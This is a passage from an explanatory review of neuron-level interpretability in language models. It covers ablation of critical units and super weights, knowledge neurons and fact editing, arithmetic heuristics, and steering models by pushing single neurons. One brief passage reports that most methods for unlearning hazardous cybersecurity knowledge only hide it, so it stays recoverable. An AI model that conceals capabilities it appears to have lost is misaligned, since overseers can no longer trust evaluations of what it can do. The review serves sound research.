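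Most of these "neurons" are outputs of the down projection, not hidden units. But the study also tests hidden units, because zeroing either the gate output or the up output of a gated neuron zeroes the neuron. When Qin and colleagues zeroed the ten highest-ranked outputs of the gate and up projections, perplexity rose from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B. Zeroing ten random outputs made almost no difference. Removing ten hidden units therefore harmed these models but did not make them collapse.

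### A few enormous values

The most likely explanation comes from earlier work on the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few values in the stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. ("Activation" here means any value in the stream, not the output of a neuron.) When Llama-2-7B processes a short sentence, most of the roughly 40,000 values in the stream after a middle layer are below 1, but up to four are in the hundreds or thousands. These massive activations are always at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and they appear only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

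They also barely depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest one averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in two ways and measured perplexity:

| massive activations | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| set to zero | infinite | 5,729 |
| set to their averages | 5.47 | 4.88 |

Both replacements remove any information the values carry about the particular text, but only one harms the model. The model therefore needs the values to be large but doesn't need them to vary. Nearly all the damage comes from what Li and Janson call spoofing.

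One use for such constants is in attention. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is relevant. In the layers after the massive activations appear, most of the attention goes to the tokens that carry them. Their contribution is nearly the same at every position, so it acts as a constant offset. To test this account, Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with built-in constants for attention to use. It performed as well as the ordinary version and never developed massive activations. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* adds that these tokens' enormous vectors all point in the same direction, whatever text the tokens represent.

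Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced the enormous values to individual weights. In the original Llama 7B, neuron 7003 in layer 2 has an unusually large activation, and one entry of its output vector turns this into a massive value in coordinate 3968 of the stream. They call this entry a super weight. Zeroing this one weight out of about 7 billion raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211 and cut average accuracy on a set of standard tests from 70% to 35%. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights raised perplexity only to 6.08. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, the super weights write to coordinates 2533 and 4743, which are among the coordinates Sun and colleagues identified in those models.

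A super weight belongs to a neuron in the strict sense, so zeroing neuron 7003 should do at least as much damage as zeroing the super weight alone. Losing the massive value explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive value, the model regained only about 42% of the lost accuracy.

A weight isn't critical just because it is large. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights, with no measurable effect. They ran 1,000 texts through OLMo-1B, and the same nine weights produced the largest spikes every time.

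### Why the last unit matters so much

Normalisation could explain why nothing much happens until the last critical unit goes. Before each block reads the stream, RMSNorm divides every value by

RMS = √(average of the squared values)

Suppose that one token's vector has 4,096 values, of which two are 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest are all 0.3. A block then reads the following, leaving aside the learned scaling of each coordinate:

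| large values present | RMS | what an ordinary value of 0.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 and 1,500 | 46.9 | 0.006 |
| 1,500 only | 23.4 | 0.013 |
| neither | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Either large value alone keeps the ordinary values close to zero. Removing both makes the ordinary values about 150 times larger, and later layers then receive a vector unlike any they received at that position in training.

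Another experiment by Qin and colleagues supports the idea that size matters more than content. They multiplied the outputs of the seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B by various factors:

| factor | perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| −5 | 189 |

Reversing the signs of the units' values did far less damage than removing the units. If the values encoded something about the text, reversing them should have been worse, because later layers would receive the opposite signal instead of none. RMS depends on the squares of the values, so it stays the same when their signs change. But the toy calculation can't explain why the model had already collapsed at a factor of 0.3, where a value in the thousands would still be far larger than the others. Normalisation is probably only part of the mechanism.

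Enormous values might also explain why the critical units cluster in the first and last layers. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations appear suddenly in an early layer and shrink in the last few. To shrink them, a late layer has to add large values of the opposite sign, and the model may depend on cancelling the activations as much as on creating them.

Qin and colleagues deny that their units are merely outliers in scale. They show that the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision and that no value overflows, which rules out rounding errors but not large values. They also report that the normalisation values changed by exactly zero on average, which is hard to believe when the predictions changed so much. Stronger evidence against the outlier explanation is that ranking units by activation size did not find the critical sets. Zeroing up to 1,000 of the most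 active units raised perplexity much less than zeroing those sets did. A ranking that averaged over tokens could have missed values that are huge at only one or two of them, but this is a guess. Qin and colleagues leave open whether their units are related to attention concentrating on a few tokens. They could learn a lot by holding the units at their average values, which should do almost no harm if the units only supply constants.

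### Does a model that writes only symbols lack its language neurons?

In their conference slides, Qin and colleagues say the benchmark results confirm that the critical units "control fundamental language processing capabilities". If the units controlled only language processing, removing them should leave other abilities intact. But without them, Llama-3.3-70B answered "What is 2 + 2?" with backslashes instead of the digit 4, and its scores for mathematics and code fell to zero along with the rest. We would expect such broad damage if the units support every computation in the model.

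Evidence also suggests that a model can lose the ability to write but keep much of its knowledge. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the super weights of OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Yet the model still gave the right answer the highest probability on 60.5% of a set of four-option science questions, compared with 73.3% before and about 25% by chance. This test didn't require the model to write anything. The smaller OLMo-1B fell almost to chance, at 27%, so models don't always keep their knowledge.

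Repetition is a common symptom of damage in general. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) found that models with parameters removed to make them cheaper to run often repeat the same words or phrases. Changing only a few tokens where a loop begins often prevents it. A row of backslashes may therefore come from one bad token that the model kept copying, and its exact form is weak evidence about the missing neurons.

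The symptom also depends on how one measures it. Yu and colleagues measured probabilities after removing Llama 7B's super weight and found that "the" became about twice as likely, the full stop five times and the comma ten times. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at only 9.0%. Wesel (2025), in *Language Models Are Getting Harder to Kill*, prints an answer from the same damaged model that mixes punctuation with Greek and Chinese characters. The probabilities may simply show that a model with little usable information falls back on common tokens. They could also mean that the super weight suppresses very common words, but the printed answer suggests a different function.

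*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* tested two models that describe pictures, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with about 7 billion parameters. In LLaVA, zeroing four outputs of the down projection multiplied perplexity by several thousand. The same four outputs had this effect for pictures of ten kinds of object, including dogs, sofas and trains. Two were in layer 1 and two in layer 30, counting the model's 32 layers from 0. Zeroing five gate units, which are neurons in the strict sense, had a similar effect. The model then either repeated strings of characters or ended its answer immediately.

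Damaging the parts that process images instead produced descriptions that no longer matched the pictures, while perplexity rose at most fivefold. In LLaVA, this required damaging 17% to 30% of the units in the vision encoder, the network that turns a picture into vectors. The contrast shows that the fragile point is in the language part of the model. However, it is only half of a double dissociation, because if a model can't write, we can't tell whether it still recognises the picture.

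InstructBLIP may have a small critical set of units, although it seemed much more robust than LLaVA and collapsed only after the researchers removed at least 1,000 units. Its language part, like LLaVA's, was fine-tuned from Llama, and Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning left super weights in the same place in the models they checked. The researchers may have missed the critical set because they ranked InstructBLIP's units by activations multiplied by gradients, whereas they ranked LLaVA's by activations alone.

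### Neurons for spelling

Ablation can also damage a narrow skill while the model continues to produce text. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models to spell words that their vocabularies store as single tokens, for example by writing "token" as "t o k e n". This is harder than it seems, because the model receives each word as one unit rather than as separate letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of the words correctly.

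To find the neurons behind each letter position, Hiraoka and Inui estimated how much each neuron's activation, a, contributed to the probability of the correct letter. They raised the activation from near zero to its real value in 20 steps and recorded at each step how steeply the probability responded:

contribution = a × (average slope of the letter's probability over the 20 steps)

They then ablated the 100 most influential neurons for each letter position in Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell only modestly when they ablated the neurons for the first or second letter, but fell more for the third and later letters. One reason may be that the first letter is easier to recover. In three of the four models, a small classifier could identify the first letter from the word's token vector alone more than 80% of the time, and its accuracy dropped with each later letter. The first letter also had the most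 influential neurons, so ablating 100 removed a smaller share of them.

This result is more specific than a general collapse, but it doesn't establish what the neurons do. Hiraoka and Inui report no comparison with random neurons and no test of other abilities, so the 100 neurons for the third letter might serve that position, spelling in general, or any task that requires outputting single letters. The sets for different positions also overlap. Because each set is defined by position, the experiment can't reveal a neuron for a particular letter, such as "k".

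### Neurons for sums

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave four models short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced each neuron's activation with its value from a different problem. Only a few neurons had a large effect. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance when the researchers held the others at their average activations.

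Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. No neuron needs to know that 226 − 68 is 158, because several rough rules can add up to the right answer. Here is an invented case with three neurons:

| neuron promotes | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
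|---|---|---|---|---|
| results from 150 to 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| results from 140 to 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| results ending in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules. Without the first neuron, 148 ties with 158, so the model might get this sum wrong, but removing that neuron wouldn't cause mistakes on sums it doesn't respond to.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. To identify the rule behind a neuron, they multiplied its activation on each sum by the amount its output vector favours the correct answer. They then listed the sums with the highest products and compared them with the sums that a given rule covers. If the overlap was greater than 60%, they assigned the neuron to that rule. At least one rule fitted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. (Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and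 seem to pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.)

For each rule, they then ablated all the neurons assigned to it and tested the model on 100 sums that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. The intact model had answered all 200 correctly. After the ablation, the model did worse on the sums that the rule covers than on the others, as the researchers had predicted from the neurons' activations and weights.

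Of these experiments, only the arithmetic one showed a specific effect that was predicted in advance. The rule determines which sums should go wrong, and the remaining sums show whether the model has merely become worse at arithmetic. Removing the critical units made nearly all of the model's abilities fail, and nobody had predicted which ones would. The spelling experiment damaged the skill that the researchers used to select the neurons, but it lacked the controls needed to tell how specific the damage was.

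The arithmetic test still applies to groups of neurons that share a rule, so it doesn't show how often removing one neuron changes an answer. The 91% also comes from neurons the researchers selected for their effect on arithmetic and labelled using only arithmetic problems. Neuron 12439 may have a clear role in subtraction and a different one in a news report or a recipe.

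## Are facts held in single neurons?

A model can use a few rough rules to pick out the answer to 226 − 68, but it has to memorise the capital of Ireland from its training text. The evidence suggests that many neurons contribute to recalling such a fact. Some of them have functions that a person can name, but the clearest cases serve more than one fact. This is a looser arrangement than the one in an influential account that places each fact in a handful of neurons in the MLP layers.

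### The MLP as a memory

The account starts from a similarity that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined in detail. A key-value memory compares a query with a set of keys and returns the values whose keys match. An MLP layer made of plain neurons has almost the same form:

MLP output = sum over all neurons of ReLU(in · x) × out

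A neuron's input vector acts as the key and its output vector as the value. A neuron that held the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland would have a key matching "The capital of Ireland is" and a value pointing towards "Dublin". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still gives "knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of the layer.

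Geva and colleagues tested both the keys and the values in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For the keys, they picked ten random neurons from each layer and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the fragments. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the fragments often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television programmes. Three out of 25 fragments is a low threshold, and an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron doesn't fit well with the idea that each neuron holds one fact.

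"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" multiplied each neuron's output vector, or value, by the unembedding matrix to find the token it promoted most, then checked whether that token came next in the text fragment that activated the neuron most strongly. In the first ten layers, it almost never did. In the upper layers, the promoted token matched the next one for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Keys and values are therefore connected, but this strict test detects the connection in only a small minority of neurons. The clearest cases are neurons that complete set phrases. One neuron in layer 15 promotes "part", which was the next word in 92% of its 50 strongest fragments, including one that ended "owing in large part".

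### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, moved from phrases to facts. They used BERT, an older model that fills in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing it. The version they chose has 36,864 neurons. It counts as knowing a fact if it completes "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin". Their method finds the neurons behind a fact in four steps:

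1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different words.
2. On each prompt, score how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the right answer, with the 20-step calculation that Hiraoka and Inui later used for spelling.
3. Keep the neurons whose score is more than a fifth of the highest score on that prompt.
4. Of these, keep only the neurons that most of the prompts have in common. This should remove neurons that respond to the wording.

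Over 27,738 facts, the method found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The researchers had adjusted the cut-off in the last step until the average for each kind of fact lay between two and five, so this figure doesn't show how compactly BERT stores facts. They also scored neurons only at the blank, so the method would miss any neuron that contributed only at another word, such as "Ireland".

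They then set the selected neurons to zero or doubled their activations. For comparison, they did the same to neurons that they had chosen simply for being highly active:

| intervention | change in the right answer's probability, knowledge neurons | same, highly active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The method selects neurons for their effect on this probability, so some change was expected, and only its size is informative. If BERT assigned "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, a 29% fall would leave 0.43. That halves the odds, but "Dublin" could easily remain the top answer.

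The two neurons for the Irish fact had an average activation of 5.77 on a web page's statement that Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland, with "Dublin" blanked out. On a sentence that mentioned Dublin and Ireland without calling Dublin the capital, the average was −0.30. So these neurons do not simply supply "Dublin" wherever it fits. They may have more to do with capitals in general, since two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared 0.09.

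Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole kinds of fact. For each kind, they took the 20 neurons that turned up most often and set their output vectors to zero:

| kind of fact erased | change in its perplexity | change in perplexity for other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| place of birth | +106.6% | +1.1% |
| citizenship | +36.7% | +4.2% |
| occupation | +128.2% | +4.3% |
| place of work | +141.2% | +10.1% |

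This is the study's best evidence that the neurons are selective, because the erasure mostly damaged the intended target. But it concerns kinds of fact rather than individual facts. BERT was also bad at some of these facts before the erasure, with a perplexity of 1,450 on places of birth, compared with about 120 on the other kinds.

Finally, they tried to replace one answer with another by rewriting the output vectors of about four neurons:

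new output vector = old output vector − t + 8t′

Here t and t′ are the vectors for the old and new answers. The new answer ranked first in 34.4% of cases, and never when the researchers rewrote random neurons. But random neurons are a weak control here too, because adding eight times the vector for "Rome" to any neuron that is strongly active at the blank would push the output towards "Rome", whatever the neuron did before. The edit therefore shows that the knowledge neurons are active at the blank, but not that they held the old fact.

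### Knowledge or word patterns?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They gave BERT sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses", where "those" is correct and "that" is not. The method identified one neuron for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". It identified the plural neuron (layer 9, neuron 1094) for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and for none of the singular combinations.

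When the researchers zeroed the plural neuron, words such as "both" and "several" also became less likely, although the researchers had not used those words to find the neuron. Most singular words became more likely, and the probabilities of words that go with either singular or plural nouns changed little. By the standards of this literature, this is good evidence that a single neuron has an identifiable function.

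Niu and colleagues nevertheless deny that the neuron stores knowledge of grammar. Zeroing it also reduced the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but does not require them, as in "scattered rioting". They conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to appear together. They draw the same conclusion about knowledge neurons in general, because the neurons identified for facts and for grammar were similar in number and in the same upper layers.

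They also object that the effects are weak. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and the wrong word in at most 5.2% of sentences. For facts, they cite tests by other researchers in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.

The weak effects are the more serious objection to the claim that a handful of neurons holds a fact. The MLP layers could still hold the fact, because a method that selects only about five neurons would miss any others that contribute. The "scattered" objection depends more on how one defines knowledge. A neuron that promotes words according to how often they occur with plurals reflects a real pattern in English, even if grammar books don't describe it that way.

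To test a stronger kind of edit, Niu and colleagues turned to ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. ROME does not single out neurons. It adds multiples of one vector to the output vectors throughout a layer. On the exact statement it targets, it works almost every time, with success rates from 96% to 100% in these tests. The change often fails to carry over to other statements of the same fact:

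| edit to GPT-2 XL | what changed | what did not |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's capital becomes Rome | "The capital of Canada is" now leads to "Rome" | "Ottawa is the capital of" still leads to "Canada" |
| a lawyer treats toothache | "toothache" now leads to "lawyer" | "tooth pain" still leads to "dentist" |
| "the authors" takes "is" | "The authors near the taxi drivers" now leads to "is" | "The pilots near the dancers" still leads to "are" |

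Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that ROME changes links between particular words rather than knowledge, which ought to survive a change of wording. But the Canadian case could also arise if a model stores the step from Canada to Ottawa separately from the step from Ottawa to Canada. Changing one would then leave the other intact, even though both are stored facts. The toothache case is harder to explain this way, because the direction is the same and only the name of the complaint differs.

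### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues chose to edit the middle layers based on causal tracing. In this method, researchers add noise to the tokens that name the subject until the model gets the answer wrong, then restore the original internal values one place at a time to see where this brings the right answer back. The results suggested that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve a fact and that attention near the end copies it to the output. When Niu and colleagues repeated the tracing on grammar, they could not tell these two stages apart, and the same was true of many facts.

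*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared the results of causal tracing with the success of ROME edits and found that the place where tracing located a fact did not predict where an edit would work best. The two places should match if tracing finds where a fact is.

An edit can add new information without altering what the model already stored. Every layer writes to the same residual stream, so an edit that promotes "Rome" strongly enough can outweigh "Ottawa", even in a layer that played no part in recalling "Ottawa". A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

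A model can also answer wrongly while still holding the fact. In the safety part of their work, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### The "John" neuron

Chen, Dejl and Toni observe that most attempts to locate facts have used smaller models and often single-token answers. Shone and Dunlap studied a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output.

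Their best example is the "John" neuron mentioned earlier, neuron 2760 in layer 28, which promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so all its strong contributions come from negative activations.

In the memory picture, the neuron has one value, and at least two kinds of text match its key. A more natural reading than saying it holds the fact about the Gospel is that other components work out which person or program the prompt is about, and this neuron helps turn the result into a word. If it held the fact about the Gospel, then by the same argument it would also hold the fact about the password cracker.

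A search for knowledge neurons could easily have listed the same neuron under two unrelated facts that both end in "John". Dai and colleagues' check on overlap would probably have missed this, because they grouped facts by relation and not by answer. The pair would have been lost among the many pairs with different answers.

### From Dallas to Austin

Some questions require a model to combine two facts. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, without writing "Texas". Researchers at Anthropic used learned features to trace these steps in another model, and Arora and colleagues later looked for them among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

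They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the logits of the model's five leading answers, and 257 neurons passed their threshold. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Two neurons represented Dallas, two Texas, six the idea of a state and six the idea of a capital. Four promoted outputting the name of a capital, and three promoted the answer "Austin".

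They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. This result would be expected if the two neurons carry the middle step, and general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce it. Changing any other group except the "state" group also altered the top answer.

The group names fit some of the neurons only loosely. According to the automated descriptions, one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The researchers also chose the 23 neurons by hand because their descriptions made sense, so the result is little evidence about the other 234. They chose the factor separately for each group, from a range that goes well beyond switching neurons off, so the experiment is stronger evidence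 that these neurons can change the answer than that the model needs them.

One neuron from the group that promotes naming a capital had a large effect by itself. Arora and colleagues scaled the activation of this neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, to levels between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions of the same form. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

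The neuron has only one output vector, which points the same way whether the answer is Austin or Sacramento, so it cannot store the name of each capital. It seems to favour capitals over states, while other neurons determine which state is in question. Zeroing it could make the model get dozens of facts wrong without deleting any of them.

### Distributed but readable

Single neurons with this much influence over a fact appear to be uncommon. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They also found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and that the model recalls facts through several interpretable paths. They conclude that facts are distributed across many neurons but are still interpretable.

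An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that "John" leads "Luke" by 3 logits as the author of the fourth Gospel, and that six neurons each contribute 0.8 to that lead, while other components favour "Luke" by 1.8. If no later layer compensates, removing one neuron leaves a lead of 2.2 and removing three leaves 0.6. The answer changes only when a fourth is removed, so a researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would never see a mistake. Yet each neuron could have a simple label: one might promote "John" in any context, another might promote English names that begin with J, and a third might respond to the last item in a well-known series.

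The same fact would be unreadable if the neurons' individual labels didn't indicate their combined effect. Suppose one neuron promotes both "John" and "carrot", and another promotes "John" and suppresses "carrot". Together they promote only "John", but nobody would guess from either one that it helps to recall who wrote a Gospel. Superposition would produce cases like this, where unrelated contributions cancel out across neurons. Shone and Dunlap's result is evidence that most neurons involved in recalling a fact don't work this way.

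Geva and colleagues found earlier that, in at least 68% of their examples, the token a layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron in it. Readable neurons can still produce this result. Several neurons may each promote a range of answers, as the arithmetic neurons do, and their combined output may most strongly promote an answer that was not the top one for any of them.

"Related to the fact" is a lenient standard, however, because a neuron that promotes biblical names is related to the authorship of the fourth Gospel but also to thousands of other facts. Someone who saw only the labels might recognise the general subject but not which fact the model was recalling. The number of neurons is also an obstacle. A single question about Dallas involved 257 of them, even after a threshold had removed the minor ones. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit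 still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways of grouping and describing them.

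## What does pushing a neuron show that removing it does not?

Removing a neuron takes away only what it adds on a particular text. If the "John" neuron barely activates on a prompt about cooking, ablating it there changes almost nothing. Researchers can instead push the neuron by adding a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream, then read what the model writes. A push, the simplest kind of steering, works whether or not the neuron would have been active, so it can reveal effects that ablation misses. But it can also produce effects that the neuron never has in ordinary use.

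### Asking "Who are you?" after every push

In October 2026 Joshua Fonseca Rivera pushed all 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, one at a time. After each push he asked the model "Who are you?" It normally replies that it is Qwen, a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. When he pushed neuron 271 in layer 7 upward, it replied "I am a smallpox virus." The replies are in the Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*.

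The push follows a simple formula:

new stream after the layer = old stream + c × out

c = ± α × r / (length of out)

Here r is the median length of the residual stream's vectors after that layer, and α sets the strength. A plus sign pushes the neuron up and a minus sign pushes it down, so the experiment covers both poles. Dividing *out*, the neuron's output vector, by its length ensures that the added vector always has length α × r.

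Each push started at a strength of 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, the strength was lowered to 1.0, then 0.75, then 0.5, and the first coherent reply was kept. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, judged the coherence of the replies and sorted them into categories.

In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 3.9%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Each neuron received two pushes, one in each direction, so the share of neurons that can produce a persona lies between 3.9%, if both pushes always worked for the same neurons, and 7.7%, if no neuron responded to both.

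Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the only difference was which other prompts the computer processed in the same batch. Batching slightly changes how the computer rounds numbers, which matters only when the model is close to choosing a different token. The project reran 580 clear personas in three batch layouts, and 536 (92%) reproduced. Less clear personas may be less reliable. The Neuron Persona Library also warns that it used only one prompt and that no human has checked the labels.

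The rule for weakening pushes makes the neurons hard to compare, since one neuron's label may come from a push 2.5 times as strong as another's. About a million of the experiment's 1,891,603 replies were retries with weaker pushes. Each push could be retried at most three times, so over a third of the pushes gave an incoherent reply at full strength.

In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, the historian Benjamin Breen adapted the experiment to Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. He began with 400 random neurons, ten from each layer. He points out that the number of personas alone doesn't measure the pushes' effect, because Talkie often describes itself as a historical person or a member of some profession without any push. He treats a surprising reply as a lead to follow up and attaches a warning to each label that it "does not establish a neuron's function".

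Some pushes affect answers with more practical importance. In *These neurons control territorial claims*, Benson maps how pushing any of 14 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B changes which country the model names as the owner of various regions. He argues that this traces the model's geopolitical claims to specific neurons. The pushes show that one neuron's output vector can change such a claim, but a vector that favours one country's name could do so even if its neuron didn't contribute to the original answer. Benson also chose the prompts to make each neuron's influence visible, so they don't show how often the neuron matters in ordinary use.

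### How large is the push?

The French neuron from the account of ablation shows how much stronger these pushes are than normal activity. Its activation was 6 on a French sentence, and each unit added 0.2 to the logit of "maison". Suppose that its output vector has length 1 and the residual stream has length 100. The direct effects, with normalisation held fixed, would be:

| intervention on a French sentence | change in activation | change in the logit of "maison" |
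|---|---|---|
| set to zero | −6 | −1.2 |
| double | +6 | +1.2 |
| push at strength 0.5 | +50 | +10 |
| push at strength 1.25 | +125 | +25 |

Doubling a neuron's activation changes the residual stream by the same amount as zero ablation, but in the opposite direction. Even the weakest push in the Persona Library would be about eight times larger than this change. Normalisation would reduce the strongest push's effect from 25 logits to about 16, but it would shrink the rest of the stream by the same factor.

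Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, gives a way to compare pushes across neurons and models. Let g be the length of the added vector divided by the length of the stream. A neuron's output vector is usually almost at right angles to the stream, so after the push the cosine similarity between the two is:

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

Later layers mostly respond to the residual stream's direction, because normalisation removes its length. The effect of a push therefore depends on how far it turns the stream towards the neuron's output vector. Liu tested the formula in six model architectures, and it matched the measured values to two decimal places.

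Liu also looked for the point at which a push changes the model's behaviour and the point at which the text collapses into repetition or nonsense. A push can control a behaviour only if the first point comes before the second. One neuron in Qwen3-4B switched answers from English to Chinese, and one in Llama 3.1 8B made the model multiply instead of add. These thresholds, the Persona Library's pushes and the invented French neuron compare as follows:

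| g | turn towards the output vector | what it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 3° | the French neuron's normal activity on French |
| about 0.3 | 17° | switches of language or arithmetic operation; collapse in Gemma |
| 0.5 | 27° | the Library's weakest push |
| 1.25 | 51° | the Library's strongest push |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 54° to 60° | collapse in Qwen and Llama models |

The same push could therefore change the language in one model and make the text incoherent in another. The collapse points come from a small set of neurons that Liu picked for their influence. The many retries in the Persona Library suggest that other neurons in a Qwen model often cause incoherence sooner.

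Whether a particular neuron can control anything remains hard to predict. On 15 neurons not used to develop the method, Liu predicted the collapse point with an average error of 0.14 on the cosine scale. Liu also predicted whether each neuron would give coherent control and was right for 11 of them, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for ten.

### Strong when pushed, unimportant when removed

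Pushing a neuron can steer a model strongly even when removing it has little effect, because the push changes the neuron's output much more than removal does. If the neuron is inactive on the prompt, zeroing it changes nothing, while a push adds a large vector that the neuron would not have produced. Other components may also be able to compensate for the neuron's removal but not to cancel a push many times larger than its normal output.

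Later layers can add to the difference because their response to a push may not be proportional to its size. Liu found that the neurons that gave the best control had almost no effect on the relevant logits when their activations changed very slightly. Their output vectors point in directions that have little immediate effect on the answer, but later layers amplify the effect once the push is large enough. Ranking neurons by gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, found none of four such neurons. Comparing activations on contrasting prompts and then testing pushes of suitable size found all four.

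Smaller pushes stay closer to what the neuron normally does. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) doubled the activations of ten neurons that seemed to affect whether a model corrects a false assumption in the user's question. In Qwen3-4B, corrections rose from 9 to 14 on the 16 prompts used to find the neurons. In the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, the correction rate rose from 52% to 88%. Doubling leaves an inactive neuron at zero, so it also preserves much of the neuron's sensitivity to the text. But the study doubled ten neurons together, so it doesn't show that any one of them could have produced the improvement alone.

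Another way to preserve that sensitivity is to intervene only when a neuron's activation is in the range it usually takes for the target concept. In a preliminary experiment, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that this changed the concept about as well as steering on every text, with a much smaller rise in perplexity. Part of the damage from ordinary steering may come from pushing neurons on texts where they would have been serving another function.

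Pushing a neuron to the top of its natural range would be more informative than pushing it far beyond that range. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence on later computation when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A researcher could set a neuron to a value in one of these ranges on a neutral prompt and see whether the output changes as expected. If nothing happens until the push is 20 times larger, the result reveals little about what the neuron normally does.

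### A push tests a direction

The formula for the push contains the neuron's output vector but neither of its input vectors. The same formula could be applied to a random direction, a mixture of several neurons' output vectors or a vector trained for the purpose. The experiment therefore tests only the output side of the neuron and can't show when the neuron fires.

Pushing a neuron also bypasses the nonlinear function that makes individual neurons special. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 output vectors in a stream of only 4,096 dimensions, an average of 108 per dimension. With vectors pointing in so many directions, it is unsurprising that some lead to strange personas.

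A good control would push the model along random vectors of the same length. If these also produced personas 3.9% of the time, the Persona Library's overall count would not be evidence that neurons are a better unit than arbitrary directions. Individual entries could still be informative, because a particular neuron might reliably produce a particular persona. Mixtures of real neurons' output vectors would be a fairer comparison than fully random vectors, because neurons' output vectors lie mainly in some parts of the space.

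### One vector, four tasks

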